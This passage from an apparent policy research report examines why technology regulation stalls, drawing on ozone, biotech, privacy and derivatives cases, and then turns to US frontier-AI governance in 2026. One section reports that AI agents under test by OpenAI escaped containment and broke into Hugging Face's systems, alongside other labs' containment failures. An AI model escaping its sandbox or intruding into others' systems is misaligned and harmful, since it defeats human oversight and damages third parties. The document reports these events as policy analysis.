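| Request for fiscal 2027 | 650 | $410 million |

The 2007 figures come from FIA's *The facts speak* (2026), by a former acting head of the CFTC who now leads the futures industry's trade body. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), and the March 2026 figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets*. Bloomberg Government gives a higher figure for September 2025, 631, possibly because it includes employees who had agreed to resign but stayed on the payroll until the end of that month.

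Lack of money does not seem to be the immediate problem. Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026) reports that the 650 posts in the latest request are only 14 more than the year before. The 2026 budget therefore allowed for about 636 staff, 85 more than the agency had in March. The CFTC told NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) that it was on track to hire about 100 people by the end of the year. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress that 650 would leave it "adequately staffed", according to FedScoop, and that AI and surveillance tools would help it police the markets.

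Enforcement has fallen much further than staffing. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compares 58 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 with 11 in the twelve months after the administration changed in January 2025. If cases had fallen in line with staff, there would have been about 46. A former CFTC lawyer told NPR that Caroline Pham, the acting chair in 2025, had ordered staff to close all their cryptocurrency cases. Another said that, to please the industry, the administration had forced out people who brought such cases. Losing even a few experienced lawyers can also do disproportionate damage to enforcement.

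Both lawyers have left the agency, one of them involuntarily, and the CFTC says that many employees chose to leave. The staff cuts were also part of a government-wide reduction, and the administration has since requested a larger budget for the agency, so it is unlikely to want to underfund it. The fall in enforcement since 2025 therefore seems to result mainly from weak political will, made worse by lower capacity. The GAO planned to start its own review of the cuts in December 2026.

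So far the swaps rules themselves show little sign of harm. In July 2026 the CFTC dropped a reporting requirement for swaps on physical commodities, according to Traders Magazine's *CFTC Drops Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026). But dealers still have to report their swaps to central databases.

Capacity could become the main constraint if the CFTC's duties keep growing. FIA reports that the number of futures and options contracts listed for trading has risen by 167% since 2024, largely because of prediction markets and cryptocurrency. Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* reports that the agency is now using a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act to claim some authority over direct trading in cryptocurrencies, after a bill on this stalled in Congress. The administration wants industry fees to fund the CFTC, as they do the SEC, but similar proposals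 have failed before and the chairman of the Senate committee responsible is sceptical.

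## What the four cases show together

The four cases contain 23 verdicts, each covering one policy decision over one period. Three describe rules that came quickly, one describes an overreaction, and the other 19 describe a delay or a weakness in enforcement. The table dates effective enforcement from the first sign that a rule changed behaviour or that somebody was penalised for breaking it.

| Decision and period | Recognition | Binding rule | Effective enforcement | Constraint | Evidence |
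| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC spray cans, US, 1974–78 | October 1976 | March 1978 | By 1979 | None for long | Strong |
| Other CFC uses, US, 1981–83 | October 1980 | September 1987 | 1996 | Weak political will | Tentative |
| Montreal Protocol, 1985–87 | 1981 | September 1987 | 1996 | Organised opposition | Fairly strong |
| Russian CFC factories, 1996–2000 | By 1995 | 1992 | End of 2000 | Capacity | Fairly strong |
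| Illegal CFC-11, 2012–18 | 1991 | 2010 | 2019 | Capacity | Fairly strong |
| Recombinant DNA, NIH grantees, 1974–76 | October 1974 | June 1976 | 1981 | None for long | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA, private laboratories, 1977–78 | By 1977 | None | None | Organised opposition | Tentative |
| Control of US engineered crops, 1998–2008 | June 1986 | June 1987 | Partial, from 2002 | Capacity | Fairly strong |
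| New US crop rules, 2008–20 | October 2008 | May 2020 (void since 2024) | None | Weak political will | Tentative |
| EU halt on crops, 1998–2004 | June 1999 | April 2004 | – | None; officials overestimated the health risk | Fairly strong |
| Gene therapy reports, 1995–2000 | 1983 | By 1990 | January 2000 | Capacity | Fairly strong |
| Synthetic DNA orders, US, 2010–23 | June 2007 | September 2024; now November 2026 | None yet | Weak political will | Tentative |
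| Children's privacy, US, 1998–2001 | June 1998 | October 1998 | April 2001 | None for long | Strong |
| General privacy law, US, 1998–2000 | May 2000 | None | None | Recognition | Strong |
| The same, 2001–18 | May 2000 | None | None | Weak political will | Tentative |
| The same, 2022–26 | May 2000 | None | None | Organised opposition | Fairly strong |
| GDPR, cross-border cases, 2018–23 | By January 2012 | April 2016 | Partial, from 2019 | Capacity | Fairly strong |
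| Derivatives, 1994–98 | Spring 1998, at one agency | July 2010 | March 2013 | Recognition | Tentative |
| Derivatives, 1998–2000 | Spring 1998, at one agency | July 2010 | March 2013 | Organised opposition | Strong |
| Derivatives, 2001–08 | May 2009 | July 2010 | March 2013 | Recognition | Tentative |
| CFTC swaps rules, 2010–13 | May 2009 | July 2010 | March 2013 | Capacity | Tentative |
| SEC swaps rules, 2010–21 | May 2009 | July 2010 | Late 2021 | Weak political will | Tentative |
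| CFTC enforcement, 2025–26 | May 2009 | July 2010 | Much reduced since 2025 | Weak political will | Tentative |

"Weak political will" here includes a crowded agenda. The table leaves out a few minor verdicts, such as those on CFC smuggling and commodity position limits. Including them would add one or two to the total for every constraint except recognition.

### What held regulation back, and when

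Implementation capacity and weak political will each explain six of the 19 delays, organised opposition explains four, and poor recognition explains three. So for ten of the delays, neither recognition nor capacity is the best explanation.

All six verdicts of weak political will are tentative, partly because the coding rules make this the default verdict when there is no evidence that anyone blocked a solution. Of the nine verdicts with better evidence, five are for capacity, three for opposition and one for recognition.

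The constraint tends to shift to later stages over time. Eleven of the delays came before the relevant binding rule existed, and capacity explains none of them. Eight came afterwards, and capacity explains six. The method produces part of this pattern, because a shortage of inspectors is rarely visible until there are rules to enforce. DNA screening before 2010 comes closest to an exception, since officials chose voluntary guidance partly because binding rules would have required a new regulatory system.

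The constraint can also move back to an earlier stage. In derivatives, it shifted from recognition to opposition, then back to recognition, because Congress took away the power of the one agency that had recognized the danger.

Regulators' limited capacity was a shortage of funds in Russia and at the CFTC, but in the other four cases they mainly lacked data or a legal power. In one case, for example, they did not know where some test crops were growing, and in another they could not make a slow Irish regulator send them a draft.

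The shortest time from recognition to a binding rule was four months, while in the slowest case there was still no rule after more than 26 years. Four rules came within two years of recognition. Three of these (on spray cans, recombinant DNA and the first engineered crops) did not need a new law from Congress on the subject, and the fourth, on children's privacy, passed as part of a spending bill. Officials who can act under existing powers avoid the legislative stage, where opposition was most effective. Existing powers do not guarantee a rule, however, since the CFTC had them in 1998 and lost them because it used them.

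### Recoding the doubtful periods

Ten of the 19 verdicts are tentative, so the totals could easily be different. The next table shows the totals with the doubtful periods assigned to their most plausible alternative verdicts.

| Coding | Recognition | Weak political will | Organised opposition | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Doubtful periods moved to opposition | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
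| Doubtful periods moved to capacity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Doubtful periods moved to recognition | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Tentative verdicts left out | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Missing data counted as poor recognition | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The second row moves the six tentative periods in which an identifiable opponent acted, for example by lobbying or cutting a budget. The third row moves DNA screening, the SEC's swaps rules and the CFTC's recent enforcement, treating an agency's crowded agenda as a staff shortage. The fourth row moves three periods in which experts thought the risk was small or shrinking.

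Opposition ranges from three periods to ten, so we cannot tell from the cases whether it matters more than capacity. Recognition never leads alone, although it ties for first twice. It would lead clearly, with nine periods, if both recodings that favour it were right.

The last row depends on what counts as recognizing a problem. Regulators did not know about the illegal CFC-11, the stray crops or the unreported reactions to gene therapy, so in everyday language they had failed to see a problem. But they had already accepted that each was dangerous and had made rules about it. They needed measurements and reports, which a briefing on the dangers would not have supplied. In every version except this one, capacity is the most common constraint once a binding rule exists.

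### Famous cases and hindsight

The 19 periods are not a representative sample. People write about technologies that led to a treaty, a scandal or a crash, and these four are among the best documented. This probably makes poor recognition look rarer than it is, because a risk that officials never notice produces no hearings, bills or memos to study. The sample probably also misses successes in which an agency quietly dealt with a danger under an old law. The count also depends on how finely each case is divided. Six of the periods come from derivatives and four from ozone, and periods within one case are hardly independent.

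AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) shows how selection and hindsight can mislead. It lists twelve events that raised concern about a technology, and new controls of some kind followed ten of them. But people remember an alarming event partly because something came of it, so the list can't show how often such events lead to nothing. It also presents the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole's discovery, though governments had agreed on the convention two months before scientists reported the hole. AI Impacts does warn that it is less confident about entries it did not study in depth.

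Two other entries are mad cow disease and Dolly, the cloned sheep. Neither had much to do with engineered crops, as AI Impacts acknowledges, but opposition to those crops rose sharply in many European countries in the years around them. Public concern about a technology can therefore grow without anyone learning more about it.

Hindsight also affects whose warnings people remember. Brooksley Born became famous because the financial crisis made her questions look important. The biologists who worried about cancer-causing bacteria in 1974 were at least as expert in their field, but they greatly overestimated the risk. Officials at the time could not know which warning would turn out to be right. A fair test of recognition would examine how officials handled all the warnings they received, including false alarms, but no record of this seems to exist for these cases.

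### When laws outgrow the agencies that enforce them

Much larger studies support the finding that capacity matters most after a law has passed. The political scientists Christoph Knill and Yves Steinebach and their colleagues have studied whether governments adopt policies faster than they build the administrations to carry them out.

Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2023), in *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, studied environmental and social policy in 21 rich democracies from 1976 to 2018. They measured the burden on agencies with a grid. The environmental grid has 50 targets, such as nitrates in water, on one side and 13 types of instrument, such as bans and taxes, on the other. A government fills a cell when it uses that instrument on that target. Portugal had filled 2% of the 650 cells in 1976 and 33% in 2018.

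To measure capacity, they combined indicators of the quality of the civil service, tax collection and official statistics with one indicator specific to each field. They put burden and capacity on a common scale and calculated the gap between them. A gap of zero means that both are average or have moved together. Italy had the largest average gap in environmental policy, at 1.97, and Norway the smallest, at −1.65. Once the gap reached about 1, additional policies did little good.

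The gap was smaller where the officials who write policies must also fund their implementation and answer for it, and where the agencies that implement policies have a say in drafting them. From the lowest to the highest score for these links, the expected gap fell by almost 1.5 standard deviations in social policy, but by less than 0.5 in environmental policy.

*The more the better?* (Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more rules produce a cleaner environment, using a similar grid for 13 European countries from 1980 to 2010. France, for instance, went from 10 filled cells in 1980 to 113 in 2005. At first, more rules seemed to go with better environmental quality, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for both rising almost everywhere. More rules improved the environment only where administrative capacity was high enough. The formula *S* = *r* × *e* ×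 *c* predicts this, because another law adds almost nothing when *c* is close to zero.

But the measures are crude. The grid counts a strict limit and a lax one equally. Limberg and colleagues used two measures of capacity, one of which records whether a country has bodies such as an environment ministry or a sustainability council. Governments that care about the environment are more likely to create such bodies, so some of the apparent effect of capacity may be an effect of political will.

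Overloaded agencies seldom collapse. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Triage Bureaucracy*, report that the stock of environmental policies in six countries grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020, while administrative resources stagnated or fell. Agencies coped through "triage", delaying or dropping some tasks to get others done. Zink (2024), in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, compared 16 agencies in five countries and attributed the differences in triage to how easily politicians can blame the agency, whether it can obtain more resources, and how committed it is to making up for the overload. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency was among those that coped well. The country's data protection regulator has a much worse reputation, so general state capacity is a poor guide to how well a country will implement a particular law.

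All this research begins with policies governments have already adopted, so it cannot show how often capacity matters compared with opposition or poor recognition of the problem. It also concerns fields older than AI, although Demková and De Gregorio (2025), in *The Looming Enforcement Crisis in European Digital Policy*, see a similar problem in how quickly the EU has added digital laws.

### Capacity that somebody chose to withhold

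A gap between laws and the capacity to implement them can arise without anyone planning it. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues argue that politicians gain more from announcing a policy than from paying for its administration, because voters can rarely tell who made an agency work better. But Knill and colleagues warn that governments can also create such gaps on purpose. Their example is the second Trump administration, which cut the staff of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, by more than 90%.

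Among the six capacity verdicts, only the one on the CFTC after 2010 shows signs of this. Opponents can also weaken a law while legislators are still writing it, by getting a deadline or a power to inspect left out, which leaves less evidence than a budget cut. Nobody has shown that the GDPR's missing deadline for investigations arose this way, but the companies that Ireland supervises had little reason to object to it. The count of four verdicts of organised opposition is therefore probably a minimum.

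### How far the cases can inform AI

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, which is another kind of selection.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
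| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A footnote limits the entry on military uses of genetic engineering to the time of the Asilomar conference. Without that limit, the entry would be hard to accept, since the DNA screening rules exist because someone could turn the technology into a weapon.

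The model Vermeer recommends depends on how AI turns out. If AI proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, nuclear controls are the best guide. If the risks are small, private bodies could set standards, as they do for the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer favours shared norms among developers, as in genetic engineering, and warns against repeating what the US did with encryption.

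The encryption case involves a type of failure that barely appears with the other technologies. US officials saw early on that strong encryption would hinder their intelligence gathering, and they had the legal power to restrict exports. Determined users obtained it anyway, American software companies lost sales abroad, and weakened versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. More staff would hardly have helped, because the officials were trying to contain knowledge and software, which people can copy. Vermeer thinks governments might face the same difficulty with openly released AI models.

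AI also changes much faster than the technologies in the four main cases. CFCs were the same chemicals in 2010 as in 1987, so a ban on them did not go out of date. An average US rule takes ten months to finish, and the leading AI developers release several new models in that time. This strengthens the case for rules that officials can adjust quickly, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust its controls. It is also a reason to build capacity before a law passes, since the technology may have changed by the time an agency that waited is ready.

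Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and CFC production and derivatives dealing were similarly concentrated. A regulator with few firms to watch needs fewer inspectors, but those firms can also organise against a law more easily, as the CFC producers and derivatives dealers did. The comparison holds only while AI development stays concentrated. Vermeer points out that controls on specialised hardware may stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

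Substitutes made the ozone problem easier to solve, and CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business. A company that sells only advanced AI would have no substitute product or other business to rely on if a law limited how capable its models may be, so it would probably resist longer than DuPont did. A law that requires testing or better security leaves the product on the market. It is closer to the rule that made dealers clear their swaps, which was costly but did not end the business.

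The harm is also harder to observe. Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 from hundreds of miles away, but outsiders cannot measure how a model behaves while a company is testing it privately. Regulators will depend on what developers tell them, much as they did with AIG's swaps and the gene therapy trials. This finding probably carries over best to AI, since four of the six capacity failures came from missing data or powers.

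Low visibility makes recognition harder too. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed than nuclear ones, and that a pause in AI research was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. Biologists agreed to a pause in 1974 before anyone had been hurt, but they were a small community, and many depended on the same funder.

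## AI in the United States

In late 2023, President Biden's order on AI required developers of the largest AI models to share some of their safety test results with the federal government, although no AI system had yet caused a disaster. The requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Goldman (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Trump's advisers considered such safety policies too burdensome. No federal law has replaced the requirement, but three states now have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

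Under the coding rules, officials with power to act had recognised a problem by late 2023. Because the federal rule needed no new law from Congress, it came quickly, but the next president could also easily remove it.

### What voters say, and what they bring up themselves

Most Americans support AI regulation when a pollster asks about it. In October 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The question combined safety with data security, so the result can't show how many people worry about the more extreme dangers.

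Very few people bring up AI unprompted. For Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, interviewers ask people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the closest category to AI, while 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. The technology figure had been 1% or less every month since March, although AI incidents were in the news for much of that time.

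The category probably misses some concern about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to it may answer "unemployment". Abortion and guns also scored 1% or less, but politicians still fear the voters who care about them, who belong to large, well-organised movements. Politicians who ignore AI safety have less to fear, so public opinion on AI probably contributes more to recognition of the problem than to political will.

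### Forty members of Congress

A small but growing number of members of Congress talk about the more extreme dangers of AI. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay that calls for more advocacy, counts 40 current members (about 7% of Congress) who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. AGI is AI that could do most mental work as well as people can, and loss of control means people could no longer correct or stop an AI system.

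Members of Congress who discuss AGI do not necessarily want to regulate it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an earlier survey, used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them. It found about 20 members who took AGI seriously, but roughly a third of those it names worried only or mainly about losing a race with China, and might well oppose a law that slowed American companies. The search found no substantial statement from 151 members, although some of them may have opinions that it missed.

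It also matters which members are concerned, because a majority leader can schedule a vote, which even 40 ordinary members can't do. In September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people familiar with the bill thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. By that September, at least some of the people who control the Senate's agenda had accepted that government should act.

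### Where state bills get stuck

States have done more than Congress. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues analysed 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. The number of bills grew more than 35-fold over that period, but most never reached a vote by the full chamber.

The study used a two-stage "hurdle" model to estimate what helps a bill reach a floor vote and what then helps it become law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier at the first stage, and cross-party support was decisive at the second. In the formula *S* = *r* × *e* × *c*, *e* is then the chance that a bill reaches the floor multiplied by the chance that it becomes law once there. If 20% of bills reached the floor and 60% of those became law, *e* would be 12%. Doubling the first chance would double *e*, but winning over the other party would do little for a bill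 stuck in committee.

The committee finding is hard to interpret because legislative leaders usually decide which committee receives a bill. They may send bills they dislike to committees they expect to block them, in which case the leaders' opposition is the underlying cause of the failure. The finding on cross-party support is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since uncontroversial bills attract such support most easily.

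Khan and colleagues also find that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate, and conclude that states are the best place to seek AI rules in the near term. They may be right, but the ratio is weak evidence, because state legislatures pass a much larger share of their bills than Congress does on almost any subject. The same caution applies to the finding in *From Proposals to Enactment* that only 4.23% of AI bills in Congress reached any final outcome, since most bills in Congress fail regardless of subject.

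Many of the state laws also do little. In 2025, 38 states passed roughly 100 AI laws, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026). Dean Ball, then a White House technology official, thought that only a few dozen of more than 1,000 bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Others set up task forces or provided money. The federation, which supports state regulation, adds that 62% of the 219 bills signed into law came from states that Trump won in 2024, so state AI laws are not just a Democratic project.

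### Three state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed the most important laws for frontier models.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The attorney general, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services |
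| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Private auditors, from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for such a company, so bad publicity may be the stronger penalty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits.

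In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Several large AI companies had opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. The compromise made the law easier to pass. It also made the law easier to enforce, because an official can see whether a company has published a document. But officials need technical staff to judge whether the document describes adequate safeguards and whether the company follows it.

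Some states have struggled with easier tasks. In 2023 California passed a law requiring an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that its agencies used to make or assist decisions. The state's technology department sent agencies two rounds of emails and then reported that there were no such systems. In *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, Siegel Singh (2026) easily found apparent counterexamples, such as software that scores unemployment claims for possible fraud. Some agencies may have interpreted "high-risk" narrowly, but nobody with the expertise to challenge them seems to have checked. SB 53 involves different officials and only a few companies, so the failure may not recur. Still, implementation capacity is the most likely weak point of the state laws.

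### The federal bills

Congress has plenty of proposals. Several concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

| Proposal | What it would do | How far it had got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Give CAISI a basis in law and up to $20 million a year | A House committee worked on it in June 2026 |
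| Great American AI Act | Give CAISI $100 million and a role in licensing private auditors of AI models; override some state laws | A discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous model | Representatives from both parties proposed it in July 2026 |
| Sanders's superintelligence bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Announced in September 2026 |
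| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Set AI safety rules | Still in preparation in September 2026 |

The fourth proposal made Bernie Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The Great American AI Act ran into the same disagreement that stopped the privacy bills. Its drafters, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, included a provision overriding state laws, which most Democrats found too broad. That "all but killed its chances" in this Congress, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The two representatives have since tried to pass parts of it separately. An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) mentioned another of their bills, the FRONTIER Act, as a sign that a federal framework was getting closer. Thune's involvement gives that optimism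 some support, but none of the proposals in the table has become law.

Industry has lobbied both for and against AI regulation. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules built around requirements it says it already meets. At the same time, a political fund financed by the company's president was spending money to oppose state regulation. The two positions are consistent if the aim is a single national standard that would require little change from OpenAI.

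### From Mythos to the June order

The events of April to June 2026 were fairly close to a natural experiment on federal regulation. Officials suddenly received striking evidence of a danger, while the president, the majorities in Congress and the law stayed the same. If failure to recognize the danger had been the main obstacle to binding rules, the government should have started writing them.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank executives to an urgent meeting. IFP, a technology policy think tank, writes that the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security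 Agency, which helps defend power grids, hospitals and banks, still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

The White House then seemed to change course. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said officials were considering an order that would require companies to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". At about the same time, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation.

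Hassett's idea did not last long. The White House's draft order was voluntary from the start. The White House planned a signing ceremony with leading technology executives for 21 May but cancelled it at the last minute because of opposition from technology executives and doubts among the president and his advisers, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409 works as follows:

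1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models pass it.
3. The government asks the developer of such a model for access up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners". The draft had said 90 days.
4. The developer may refuse.

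CSIS doubts that the order changes much, since the main American developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, and that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process are confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well it works.

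The administration could act much more forcefully when it wanted to. It used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer attributes the decision on the Anthropic models to a "war of influence" among the president's advisers and business leaders. CAISI apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

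In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help criminals. But the restriction also covered work that had been useful to the public. Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, and pointed out that its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

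### The escaped agents

A second shock, in July, involved loss of control more directly. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By late August Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI (2026). In a letter requesting hearings, published by Rep. Casar's office, House Democrats complained that Anthropic had taken months to detect three of its incidents.

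Concern then spread in both parties. According to Rozen, Republican senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face breach, and several Democrats called for new rules. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) found that lawmakers in both parties were proposing policies because they feared developers could lose control of their models.

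The White House again chose a voluntary approach. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and directed it more towards national security and foreign models. Its staff include some of the government's strongest technical experts, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

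| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly funding | About $15 million in 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times as many as CAISI |
| Power to make companies cooperate | None | None |
| Leadership | Three directors have left since early 2025 | An interim director, appointed in September 2025 |
| Findings on new models | Unpublished since June 2026 | Appear in developers' own safety reports |

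CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The British figure in the table is an estimate. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies a little under $90 million. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies $80 million.

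IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. About $52 million of the $84 million would go to hiring experts, building and running tests, and sharing the results. Most of the rest would go to computing, contractors and support staff. IFP supports a bigger CAISI and based its estimate partly on talks with organisations that do similar work, so the estimate may be high. But it covers only testing and advice, and an agency that also enforced a law would need more.

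The administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in 2027. Some House members wanted to give it more, but a procedural rule kept the AI Security and Innovation Act from authorising more than $20 million. Even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank close to Trump, has called the agency underfunded.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about the appointment. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).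 Nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported further changes at the agency on 8 November. The agency had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. It still had no permanent director, so the head of its parent institute was filling in, and it was still not publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the agency's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that this will let the White House change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money.

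The British institute shows what a testing agency can achieve without legal power. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the institute found, but none that CAISI found. This may understate CAISI's contribution, since developers can't publish findings that the government keeps secret. The British institute is also better connected, as its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. But while better capacity has improved testing in Britain, the country, like the United States, has no binding law on frontier models, and its government's AI bill has stalled.

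### Three explanations for a voluntary order

One explanation for the weak federal response is that officials recognised only the danger of cyberattacks. This probably explains what the June order covers, but it can't explain why companies are free to ignore it. The order doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control, and officials at the time talked about national security rather than the risks to humanity that had concerned the Biden administration. But if narrow recognition had been the main obstacle, officials should at least have written binding rules on cyberattacks, and they asked for voluntary access instead. After July, many members of Congress also worried about loss of control, but the White House still relied on voluntary measures.

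A second explanation is that the government lacked the capacity to do more. The uneven access to Mythos and CAISI's small budget support this, and a better-funded agency might have warned officials sooner. But CAISI had done dozens of evaluations, and the Commerce Department blocked two advanced models under existing powers. With $84 million, CAISI still couldn't make a company submit a model for testing, because no law requires it. The FTC has the same problem with privacy. There is also no sign that the White House cancelled the May signing because agencies couldn't carry out the order.

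The third explanation, that the government had useful capacity and sidelined it, has better support. The White House removed Burns, gave little weight to CAISI's findings when it blocked Anthropic's models, and stopped the agency from publishing. These actions don't prove that the White House planned to weaken CAISI. The agency kept testing models, the administration expected it to help develop voluntary standards, and moving some work to the NSA made sense because the NSA knows more about cyberattacks. The request for $27 million also doesn't look like an attempt to underfund the agency, but officials wrote it before Mythos, so it is weak evidence of their intentions since then. Sidelining CAISI made federal decisions less well informed, but restoring its influence would not by itself have made any rule binding.

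### The American verdict so far

From January 2025 to March 2026, weak political will was probably the main constraint on federal rules for frontier models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to test for national security risks, so it had recognised some of the danger, but it chose not to put duties on AI companies. This finding is tentative because some officials may have believed the remaining risks were small.

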